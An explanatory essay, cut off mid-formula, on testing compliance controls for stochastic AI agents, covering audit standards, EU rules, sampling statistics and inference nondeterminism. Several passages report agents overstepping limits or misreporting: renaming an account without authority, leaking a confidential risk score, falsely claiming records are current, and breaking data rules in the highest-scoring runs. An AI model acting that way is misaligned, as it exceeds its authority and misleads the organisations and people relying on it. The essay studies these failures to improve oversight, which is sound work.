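# Applying deterministic compliance checks to stochastic AI agents

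## Agents that vary and controls that pass or fail

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as payment, email or file systems. Companies now give agents work that falls under compliance controls, which are checks that an organisation must operate and show to be working. A control usually ends in a pass or a fail, which suits deterministic software because the same input always gives the same output. Agents are stochastic, meaning their behaviour depends partly on chance, so an agent may handle a task correctly once and mishandle the identical task later. Programmers know a smaller version of this problem as "flaky" tests. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes this comparison, noting that a test of an agent may pass in one run and fail in another even though nobody has changed the system.

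### The invoice agent

Suppose that a company gives an agent its dealings with suppliers, 10,000 tasks a month. In a typical task an invoice arrives by email, and the agent reads it, compares it with the purchase order, pays it and writes back to the supplier. Systems of this kind exist. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes accounts-payable agents that extract the data from invoices, check them against purchase orders and contracts, look for duplicates and execute the payments. The company lays down four rules:

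1. **Payment cap.** Never pay a supplier more than a fixed amount in one day.
2. **Personal data.** Never send personal data to an outsider.
3. **Confirmation.** Follow every payment with a confirmation to the supplier.
4. **Equal treatment.** Treat comparable suppliers alike.

Some breaches are harder to detect than others. A payment breaks the cap when it goes out, and anyone with the day's ledger can see it. Finding personal data in an email requires judging the text and who will read it. For a missing confirmation, an observer has to decide how long to wait before calling it missing. Unequal treatment shows up only when someone compares cases and finds, say, that the agent pays one supplier in three days and a similar one in thirty.

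### From a token to a payment

An agent combines a model with ordinary software that assembles the model's input, calls the tools and tracks the task's progress. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness. In each round, the model produces text, the harness reads it as an action (a database lookup, a payment, an email), the tool returns a result, and the harness adds the result to the input for the next round. A run is one complete attempt at one task, from the instruction to the final state, and it may take a few rounds or several hundred.

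Wang and colleagues distinguish completing a task from completing it compliantly. A run completes the task if the final state meets the goal. It does so compliantly only if the agent also had authority for every action it took and the task's fixed conditions held. An invoice agent that pays the right sum but also forwards an employee's home address to the supplier has completed the task, but not compliantly. The forbidden step can be a small part of a long record. In one run they retell, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague where some files were. It renamed its own chat account after that colleague, sent the question to somebody else and then waited for 81 turns. The unauthorized renaming was one of 98 actions.

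Chance enters the loop where the model writes its text. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how far the probabilities spread. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with a customer-service agent and only four possible next tokens, which have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1 the exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368. They add up to 19.125, so the top token gets 12.182 / 19.125, or 63.7%. Other temperatures give other shares from the same scores:

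| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The program then samples a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and picking the token whose share contains that number. At a temperature of 1, a draw of 0.30 leads to the order lookup and a draw of 0.70 to the escalation. In a chatbot, the choice might affect only the wording, but in an agent the harness turns the token into an action. A different action brings back a different result, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that result. Hydari and Iqbal stress this amplification, in which a few tokens can send a case down another branch.

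The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose sequence is determined by a starting value, the seed. With the same seed, model, input and numerical conditions, the agent writes the same text again, which is useful for replaying an incident. This repeatability is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems, because a fixed seed reproduces only one of the many runs the agent could have produced. The invoice agent may respect the payment cap under seed 7 and break it under seed 8, and in live use nobody picks the seeds that are known to pass.

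Lowering the temperature also has limits. Near zero, the program takes the highest-scoring token each time instead of drawing one at random, but Hydari and Iqbal warn that the rest of the system can still vary because databases change, tools time out, and small numerical differences on shared servers can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. The user also may not control the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*.

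The resulting variation can be large. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports repeated tests in which an agent completed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. An agent can also reach the same outcome through different steps. For example, two runs of the invoice agent may both end with a correct payment, though only one checked the supplier's bank details. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures outcome consistency and trajectory consistency separately, and notes that varying sequences of actions complicate compliance auditing.

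### What a control is

The broadest definition of "control" in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, is a measure that modifies risk, whether a process, a device or a practice. A rule is a requirement, and a control is whatever the organisation does to enforce it. For the payment cap, the control might be a sentence in the agent's instructions, a limit in the banking software or a clerk who approves large sums.

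PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing financial-reporting controls at US listed companies, distinguishes between two tests of a control. A test of design effectiveness checks whether the control would prevent or detect material errors and fraud if competent people operated it as prescribed. A test of operating effectiveness checks whether the control is working as designed. Suppose the company's control refuses any single payment above the cap. Its design is faulty because two payments on one day can together exceed the daily limit even if neither exceeds the cap. Suppose instead that the control is an instruction to the agent to add up the day's payments first. An auditor could confirm that this design is sound by reading the instruction. Whether the agent follows it is a matter of operating effectiveness, which the auditor can't determine from the text alone.

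To test whether a control operates effectively, an auditor can ask people, watch, inspect documents or perform the control again. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from least evidence to most. Testing over a longer period also gives more evidence. The PCAOB adds that an individual control can have some deviations and still count as effective. So although the verdict is pass or fail, a control can pass with some tolerated rate of failure, even if nobody has written that rate down.

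Agents do not fit this scheme well. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry lower risk than one that depends on an individual, if the company's general IT controls are effective. An agent is automated, but as with an individual, one correct performance does not guarantee the next.

### The violation rate

The verdict depends on the violation rate p, the probability that a run breaks a given rule under a stated distribution of tasks and conditions. Each run of the invoice agent breaks the payment cap with probability p, so a tester who watches one run has only one sample. If p is 5%, there is a 95% chance that the run respects the cap and the tester records a pass. The agent would still break the cap in about 500 of the month's 10,000 tasks.

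| Violation rate | Chance of passing a single check | Expected runs with a violation, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2,000 |
| 5% | 95% | 500 |
| 1% | 99% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 1 |

An agent with a 5% violation rate and one with a 0.1% rate will both almost certainly pass, so a pass hardly helps to tell them apart. A failure is more informative, since one observed violation proves that the rate is above zero. The PCAOB similarly recognises that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is.

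Small risks in individual decisions can produce a 5% failure rate across runs. If an agent makes 50 decisions in a run, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leading to a forbidden action, the chance of at least one forbidden action in the run is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

Measured rates for current agents can be far higher, at least in tests that provoke violations. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models three times on each of 41 business tasks in simulated company systems. It measured the share of answered runs with at least one violation, such as a false claim that a record was up to date or confidential data in a message to a customer. The four best models had violations in 22 to 24% of answered runs, and the worst in 55%. Every task contained something that could lead the agent astray, so these figures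 don't estimate violation rates in ordinary office work. They also have statistical uncertainty. Claude Opus 5.5 had violations in 26 of 120 answered runs, or 22%, with a 95% interval of 15 to 29%.

In one of their tasks, a customer asked about the health of its account, and the agent had to answer without revealing a confidential risk score. Twelve models revealed the score in at least one of their three runs, and seven of them did so in all three. For the other five, a single check would have passed or failed depending on which run the tester saw.

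The words "under a stated distribution" matter in the definition because an agent's violation rate depends on its mix of tasks. If a share w of the tasks is of one kind, with violation rate p₁, and the rest are of another, with rate p₂, the overall rate is w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂. In the results of Sadon and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra had no violations in 18 runs on refunds and orders, but 12 in 36 runs on confidential fields and misleading documents. Claude Opus 5.5 had 12 in 18 and 3 in 36. If those shares were the true rates, a company whose work is nine-tenths refunds and orders would see a rate of about 3% with Astra and 61% with Opus. With the proportions reversed, the rates would be about 30% with Astra and 14% with Opus.

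Two agents can also have the same overall failure rate but fail in different ways. One might break the cap in 5% of its runs on every sort of invoice, while the other handles 95% of invoices correctly and breaks the cap every time on the rest, perhaps those in a foreign currency. Repeating one domestic invoice a thousand times would expose the first agent but never the second. Real agents show both patterns. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers 507 business tasks with 20 runs of each. GPT-5.2, an older model, completed 44 tasks every time, failed 77 every time, and had mixed results on the other 386. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58% of single runs, and its estimated chance of completing a task 20 times in a row was 47%. If every task had been equally hard for it, that chance would have been about one in 50,000, so its successes must be concentrated in tasks that it almost always completes.

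Those figures measure success at the task. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) found more stability in whether agents break rules. When the researchers repeated their baseline test on some of their models, behaviour agreed across runs in 95 to 100% of 120 cases. The amount of variation between runs can therefore differ, and anyone who tests an agent has to measure it.

The invoice agent has separate violation rates for the payment cap, the personal-data rule and the confirmation rule. Equal treatment fits the definition of a violation rate less well, because a breach is a difference between runs. The company will have to measure it over groups of runs.

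The company then faces three questions. First, how many runs must it watch to justify a pass, given that a single run is such weak evidence? Second, how can it measure a harmful action so rare that a test of practical size will probably never contain it, when 10,000 tasks a month give that action many chances to occur? Third, if the company places a gate around the agent, which of the four rules can the gate guarantee, and under what assumptions? A gate is a deterministic program that inspects each proposed action before it takes effect and allows, blocks or replaces it.

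## What regulators and auditors ask for

The evidence a company needs to pass depends partly on whose rules apply. Financial auditors already test programs one way and people another, and an agent shares features with both.

### Automated and manual controls in a financial audit

Auditors test programs less than people because a program processes similar transactions the same way each time. In 2001, when US auditors were adapting their standards to computerised accounting, the Journal of Accountancy explained that the "inherent consistency of IT processing" may allow an auditor to do less testing. Auditors often use a "test of one", in which they check one transaction of each kind and assume that the program will treat the others the same way. This is a professional convention that the PCAOB does not prescribe in AS 2201, which only requires more evidence where a control carries more risk.

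Appendix B of AS 2201 allows auditors to skip some tests in later years through benchmarking. The auditor first tests an automated control to establish a baseline. The next year, the auditor checks that the program has not changed and that the company still has effective controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations. If so, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating the earlier tests. The PCAOB reasons that fully automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. Benchmarking suits controls that rarely change, that auditors can match to a defined program, and for which the company can document the program's compilation date. Even then, the auditor eventually has to establish a new baseline. For example, a control written for a file of positive amounts stops working once credits appear in the file.

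Manual controls get no such credit. Under the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, an auditor who relies on them should test whether people apply them consistently. The auditor usually tests a sample, as set out in the PCAOB's *AS 2315*. The auditor first chooses a tolerable rate, the highest deviation rate that would still support the planned reliance on the control. The standard suggests 5% or less when the auditor wants a high degree of assurance from the sample alone, and 10% or more when other tests contribute evidence. In its example with a tolerable rate of 5%, if the auditor finds no deviations in 60 items, the risk that the true rate exceeds 5% may be acceptably low. If the auditor finds two or more, they may conclude that the risk is too high. A control that failed 5% of the time would produce no deviations in only about 4.6% of 60-item samples.

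An item that the auditor can't examine, perhaps because a record is missing, ordinarily counts as a deviation. Besides counting deviations, the auditor has to consider their causes, since a deliberate irregularity calls for a wider inquiry than a careless mistake.

AS 2201 does not mention AI agents, so auditors have to reason from its principles. For example, comparing each invoice with the purchase order is a control. The auditor can test it lightly and benchmark it if a conventional program does the comparison, but draws a sample if a clerk does. Because an agent may not give the same result each time, the auditor should sample its work as they would a clerk's.

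The agent also needs the change checks that auditors apply to programs, and these are harder to carry out. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software that the customer cannot modify, because changes are then unlikely. The customer also cannot modify a model that runs on a vendor's servers, but that does not make changes unlikely. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that the vendor can change the model's weights, standing instructions or safety filters on its own schedule. A sample drawn in March may therefore not represent the agent that pays invoices in June.

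The 5% figure is also hard to apply to the invoice agent's personal-data rule. Auditors can tolerate it because a deviation from a control is not necessarily an error in the accounts. In the PCAOB's example, a payment with no evidence of approval may still have been properly authorised, so misstatements will normally be rarer than deviations. But an email that discloses an employee's home address to an outsider is already harmful, so sixty clean runs would be weak support for letting the agent send thousands of emails a month.

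Newer guidance for companies has begun to cover agents. In 2026, COSO, whose framework US companies most often use to evaluate their financial controls, issued a publication on generative AI. According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, the publication sorts the technology by capability, from extracting data to carrying out tasks autonomously, and ties the risks of each capability to the framework's 17 principles. TSCPA's *Considering Recent COSO Guidance* adds that the models being probabilistic affects how companies should design and test the controls around them.

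### The draft EU rules for making medicines

European medicines inspectors have proposed a much stricter approach. Manufacturers that supply the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of detailed rules on how to make medicines. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of inspectorates, opened a consultation on a new GMP annex about AI. PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Under the draft, manufacturers should use only models that are both static, so that they don't learn during use, and deterministic, so that identical inputs give identical outputs, in these applications.

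The draft presents the exclusion of large language models as a consequence of these criteria, but it also excludes them by name. Fixing the seed would therefore not make one acceptable, even if its output became repeatable. Manufacturers may still use language models in non-critical work if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the output is suitable.

The draft requires a statistical test for the models it permits. Before testing starts, an expert in the manufacturing process must define acceptance criteria at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces. The test data must include common and rare variations. The whole data set and each of its subgroups must be large enough to calculate the results with "adequate statistical confidence", which the draft does not quantify.

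The draft insists on determinism and also asks for statistics, which is consistent because a deterministic model can still be wrong. Suppose a model inspects photographs of vials for cracks. It always gives the same verdict on the same photograph, but it may misjudge 2% of all photographs, and the manufacturer can only estimate that share from a sample. The randomness here comes from which vials happen to come down the line. With an agent, it also comes from how the agent works on each task, but the violation rate covers both sources, and a tester estimates it in the same way, by counting failures in a number of trials. Since the draft already accepts a pass based on a sample, the need for statistics cannot be the reason for excluding variable models.

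The subgroup requirement would also be useful outside drug manufacturing. A company that applied it to the invoice agent would need enough foreign-currency invoices to assess the agent's performance on them separately.

The consultation on Europe's draft Annex 22 closed in October 2025 after drawing about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' working group is responsible for the draft, reports in *Good manufacturing practice* that the responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI. In an interview for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), the group's chair, Brendan Cuddy, said the drafters have to decide whether to consider models' impact on product quality and patient safety instead of classifying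 them as deterministic or probabilistic. He said they also have to decide how manufacturers can reduce the risks.

EMA held a workshop on the question, with an open session on 30 June 2026 and a closed session for the drafters the next day. It asked experts how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models and how far guardrails can reliably prevent or contain fabricated data. It also asked what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, and whether some critical decisions are beyond what any combination of guardrails and human oversight could make acceptable. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigned all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations, whose members stand to gain from a looser rule.

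On 4 November 2026 the annex was still a consultation draft, with the exclusion in place. Drapeau reports that the inspectors' work plan was to send the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) from June list publication for early 2027. The outcome may also matter outside Europe. According to Potter in *Innovating Regulation*, two staff members of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) serve on the drafting group. The FDA's own draft guidance of January 2025 takes a different approach, which Drapeau describes as a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for one defined use.

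The draft annex does not use the word "agent", but the exclusion covers any agent that is built on a language model or that may take different paths through the same task.

### Thresholds in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's purpose before the system goes on the market or into service. The tests must ensure that the system performs consistently for that purpose, but the Act does not require identical outputs. For an agent, this means writing down in advance what counts as a violation and what rate of violations is acceptable, so that the provider cannot choose the limit after seeing the results.

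Article 9 gives no figure for the threshold, the confidence level or the number of runs. It requires that the remaining risk be judged acceptable, but it gives no reference point for that judgement, whereas the draft annex requires the model to match the process it replaces. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, may fill in some of the detail, and a system that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. But because high-risk systems range from recruitment software to medical devices, a general standard can more easily prescribe how to choose a threshold than what the threshold should be.

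These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties would cover an agent that screened job applicants, but probably not the invoice agent, because paying suppliers is not a listed use.

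### Exclude, measure or contain

The best argument for excluding variable models is that they make continuity harder to check. Drapeau describes validation as a claim that the system operating tomorrow is sufficiently connected to the one tested yesterday. A manufacturer with a frozen, deterministic model can check part of this claim with little effort by rerunning the old test inputs, since any different answer shows that something has changed. With a variable model, a different answer may be due to chance, and it can take many runs to find out. Investigators can also reproduce a deterministic failure exactly. These advantages matter most where defects are hard to notice and the harm is severe, as with a tablet whose dose the patient cannot check.

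Drapeau lists further difficulties with language models. A manufacturer can't prove that its test cases were absent from the training data. The model's explanation of a decision may not reflect how it reached that decision, and a high token probability does not mean that a statement is true. These are good reasons for caution, but they would all remain if the model gave the same answer every time. Determinism is therefore an imprecise criterion. Requiring it could allow a repeatable model that errs in 2% of cases and exclude a variable one that errs in 0.1%.

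People who would accept variable models on statistical criteria can point out that drug manufacturers routinely manage variation, both in potency tests on living cells and in the work of human operators. Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP* makes the same comparison with visual inspection. In such cases manufacturers set limits, qualify the people and methods involved, and keep monitoring them, rather than demanding identical results. The draft annex's rule that a model must do at least as well as the process it replaces could serve as one such limit. Under that rule, the invoice agent could take over from a clerk if it broke the company's rules no more often than the clerk did, even if its own results varied.

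This comparison requires the error rate of the human process that a company wants to automate. Drapeau observes that most organisations have never measured it. A statistical criterion also requires somebody to sign a document stating how many disclosures of personal data are tolerable. The lower that number, the more runs it takes to show that the agent meets it.

Fixed controls around the agent avoid part of this difficulty. If a gate blocks every payment that would take a supplier over the daily cap, it matters much less how often the agent attempts one. The auditor can test the gate as an ordinary automated control, by setting a baseline and checking for changes. Existing audit rules allow this. Under AS 2201, auditors generally need not test redundant controls, and when they judge how serious a weakness is, they consider any compensating control precise enough to prevent or detect a material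 misstatement. The company could get a definite pass on the payment cap without estimating how often the agent tries to exceed it.

How far this works depends on the control. A program that adds up the day's payments is deterministic, but a guardrail that checks for fabricated data, or for personal data in an email, will often be a classifier with an error rate that somebody has to measure. The company then still needs a statistical criterion, for the classifier as well as the agent.

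Human review has the same weakness. Under the draft annex, a manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but it must then monitor that person's training and consistency, and may have to arrange a review of every output. Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a review that failed. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations from its manufacturing procedures, and its quality team found each rating plausible and approved it. Months later, a comparison of sites showed that one had never received a rating above medium. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this one did packaging. When the tool didn't find words such as "sterile", it rated the event low or medium, even though some of the events were high-risk.

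Drapeau nevertheless argues that the final control has to be a qualified person, because accountability cannot pass to a model. In April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. Since reviewers tend to trust automated output too much, Drapeau would test them on known failures, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. The proposal is based on a test that makers of sterile drugs already run, in which operators carry out the whole filling process with a growth medium in place of the product, and the process and the operators pass or fail together. Similarly, the PCAOB holds that auditors should treat controls that only work in combination as a single procedure. If a classifier flags some of the invoice agent's emails and a clerk decides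 which of them to send, the company should measure how often personal data gets past the agent, the classifier and the clerk combined.

The disagreement is therefore greatest over rules that no fixed program can check. Even someone who distrusts variable models could accept a gate that enforces the payment cap. If the rule concerns personal data in free text, the company has to either keep the agent off the task or state a violation rate it will accept and show that the agent, with its safeguards, stays below it.

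## Why the same agent gives different results

Token sampling is the best-known reason why an agent's runs differ, but runs also differ at a temperature of zero. Rounding in the server's arithmetic, tool results, small changes in the input and vendors' updates all contribute. Engineers can now remove much of the rounding variation, although the model then runs more slowly. Even then, a single check of a control isn't sufficient.

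### How rounding can change a token

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a format keeps three digits, and the computer has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. The exact sum is 1,012, but the computed sum depends on the order:

- **From left to right:** 1,000 + 4 is 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. The same happens with the second 4 and the third, so the result is 1,000.
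- **In pairs:** 1,000 + 4 again rounds to 1,000, but 4 + 4 is exactly 8. Then 1,000 + 8 is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Real formats differ in how many digits they keep, but the order of addition can affect the result in all of them. A language model adds up many products to score each token, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides this work among its cores. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how dividing the work can change the order. A server handling one request may split a four-number sum between two cores to keep both busy, so each core adds one pair of numbers before the two results are combined. If the server is handling four requests, each core can take whole sums and add the numbers in each from left to right. Servers process requests in batches to save time, so the rounding in the invoice agent's scores can depend on how many other customers are using the server at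 that moment.

A server repeats its answers when it receives exactly the same set of requests, but an individual user can't control the other requests, so the same prompt can get different answers. Many engineers had blamed parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this was mostly wrong. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results each time.

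Hardware can also change an agent's results. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found that three generations of Nvidia chips gave different results from the same inputs, partly because standard software chooses different routines for each chip. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) notes that outputs can also vary with the number of GPUs that share a model.

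These differences are tiny and usually leave the highest-scoring token unchanged, but they can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". In total, the model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

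### How one token redirects a run

Because each token depends on the ones before it, a single difference can lead to more. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers to prompts run alone on a server with its answers to the same prompts under normal load. The two answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most pairs shared almost no further stretches of text after it.

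*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) examines this variation across 60,000 runs on software-repair tasks. Runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. Setting the temperature to zero only delayed the divergence. For one agent, the median position of the first different token moved from 5 to 56.

In one pair of runs at zero temperature, an agent had to change how a web framework divides lists into pages. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first then searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. An invoice agent could make a similar mistake if it looked for duplicate invoices only in the current month's payments.

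Runs of the same agent can diverge at more points in a longer task. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports that one model scored 0.80 on its first run of a business software task and 0.10 on its third.

A temperature of zero can also make an agent worse. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one model solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero, while another did about equally well at both. Zero didn't reliably make scores more stable either. For a third model, the standard deviation of scores between repeated tests rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points.

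### What batch-invariant inference achieves and costs

Thinking Machines Lab proposed fixing this with batch-invariant inference, in which the server adds each request's numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling. With this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate test, however, the change increased the time to process 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42, even after some optimisation.

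Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have since added such modes. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang built on the company's work. Later measurements found larger slowdowns. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop in throughput of up to 52% in SGLang, and Zhao and colleagues measured a drop of up to 74% in vLLM. One customer's need for repeatable output can also slow down other customers' requests. When Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together, the server produced 931 tokens a second, but only about 415 when one of them required determinism.

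Newer designs reduce the cost in different ways:

- **Check and redo.** Gond and colleagues let the server write tokens at full speed, then recompute them in blocks with a fixed order of addition. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last one that matched. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check.
- **Fix the batch size.** Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone and then fill every batch to the same size with dummy entries. Throughput was 15 to 324% higher than in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, although the method wastes work when few requests are active.
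- **Design the routines for it.** *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports building batch-invariant routines for both training and use of the model, with minimal overhead.

Besides changing the batch size, a server may cut a long prompt into pieces or reuse stored work from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore defined determinism for the whole system. Two runs with the same model, configuration, prompt and sampling state must produce scores that agree to the last bit at every position both runs reach. In their tests of existing modes, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison with a Llama model. With a small Gemma model, one version of that mode matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons across batches, and in none of 90 when the server cut the prompt into different pieces. Their own server matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved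 much of its design with automated proof tools, but it was slower than vLLM and SGLang in their default modes.

Most of these guarantees hold only for fixed hardware and software. Cooper and colleagues got identical results on three generations of chips, but only for the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. A company that rents a model also depends on its vendor to offer a deterministic mode.

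### Tools, context and model updates

An agent can give different results when it receives different information, even if its arithmetic is repeatable. If the invoice agent processes the same invoice twice, the ledger already contains the first payment on the second attempt, so the agent is correct to refuse to pay again. A tester who wants to study how much the agent itself varies has to reset the ledger between runs.

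*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, where the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, where the tester freezes the environment or decides how it responds. A fixed list of saved responses isn't enough for a replay, because the agent may make a request it didn't make before. A follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), includes such a case. An agent investigated a data error in three runs, calling the same four tools in the same order each time. In two runs, it found an entry covering 50 similar cases. In the other, it worded a search differently and found no earlier fixes.

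Changes in the input can be easy to overlook. Cooper and colleagues noticed that one model's standard template inserted the day's date into the instructions. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone changed the output for up to 37.6% of prompts. This looked like a hardware fault until they held the date constant.

Adding context can also change the result. Khatchadourian tested a classifier that judged whether a banking agent could grant a customer a referral offer. When the offer had expired, the classifier still allowed it in 18 of 20 tests if the input included the agent's written reasoning, but in only one of 20 without it. The experiment covered a single task, and removing the reasoning also shortened the input, so either the reasoning's content or the added length could explain the difference.

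Vendors' unannounced changes add to the variation. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) fixed each agent's version and model name in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, but note that the software builds, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time.

The experiment also measured how often such variation leads to broken rules. Agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays, without training it on the evaluation data or using other rows of the batch being scored. Six pairings of agent and model each did the task 52 times under fixed settings. Ten of the 312 runs broke the data rules, with between zero and five of these runs per pairing. The ten included the seven highest-scoring runs, so a company that ran an agent several times and kept the highest-scoring result could select one that broke the rules.

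### Same decision, different steps

Whether an agent repeats itself depends on what the tester compares. For *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian used two sets of 50 invented cases. In one, an agent investigated suspicious transactions and had to dismiss, investigate or escalate each alert. In the other, it handled errors in financial data and had to repair, quarantine or escalate them. The study covers seven models in 12 combinations of model and task, with 2,957 runs in total. Models on local machines replayed each case eight times, and hosted models three times. The main measure was the share of cases in which every replay agreed:

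| Model and task | Replays per case | Same decision | Same sequence of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 8 | 86% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 3 | 82% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, data errors | 8 | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, data errors | 8 | 84% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 26% |

The local and hosted figures are not directly comparable because they use different numbers of replays, and more replays give more chances to disagree. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the probability that all k replays agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three replays and 43% for eight.

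Differences in an agent's steps can be harmless, as when it makes two independent lookups in a different order, but they can also affect compliance. In one case, a record contained a negative trade price, and all three runs of Claude Sonnet 4 ended with a recorded decision to quarantine it. Only the first run also called the tool that refers a case to a human, so if a rule required that referral, only that run would have complied. When the software could not read an agent's answer, it entered a default decision, which was "quarantine" for data errors, so some of the agreement among recorded decisions may come from this default.

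Khatchadourian's follow-up avoided these defaults and used newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. It replayed each case three times and measured the average share of replays that matched the most common result. That share was 94 to 95% for decisions and 67 to 69% for the sequence of tools. It fell to 45 to 52% when each tool's inputs and outputs also had to match. An auditor who looks only at final decisions would miss most of this variation.

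### Why repeatable does not mean compliant

An agent that gives the same wrong answer on every run has perfect agreement. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a rule required an agent to escalate any difference of 1,000 cents or more between two records. When the difference was 2,000 cents, a small Granite model chose to investigate instead, taking identical steps in all three runs.

A more repeatable system can be less accurate. Khatchadourian had two classifiers judge 108 banking situations three times each, using explicit rules to determine the correct verdicts. One classifier had 98.7% agreement across repeated runs, but only 54.5% of its verdicts were correct. The other had 93.1% agreement, and 82.6% of its verdicts were correct. Some of the first classifier's errors did no damage because it blocked actions it should have sent for review. But it also approved 36 of 108 requests that lacked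 necessary evidence.

Someone might accept this and still argue that a deterministic agent needs only one check, since a correct result would then stay correct. That is true only for the exact input in the check. With many different tasks, the violation rate is the weighted average

p = Σₓ P(x) · v(x)

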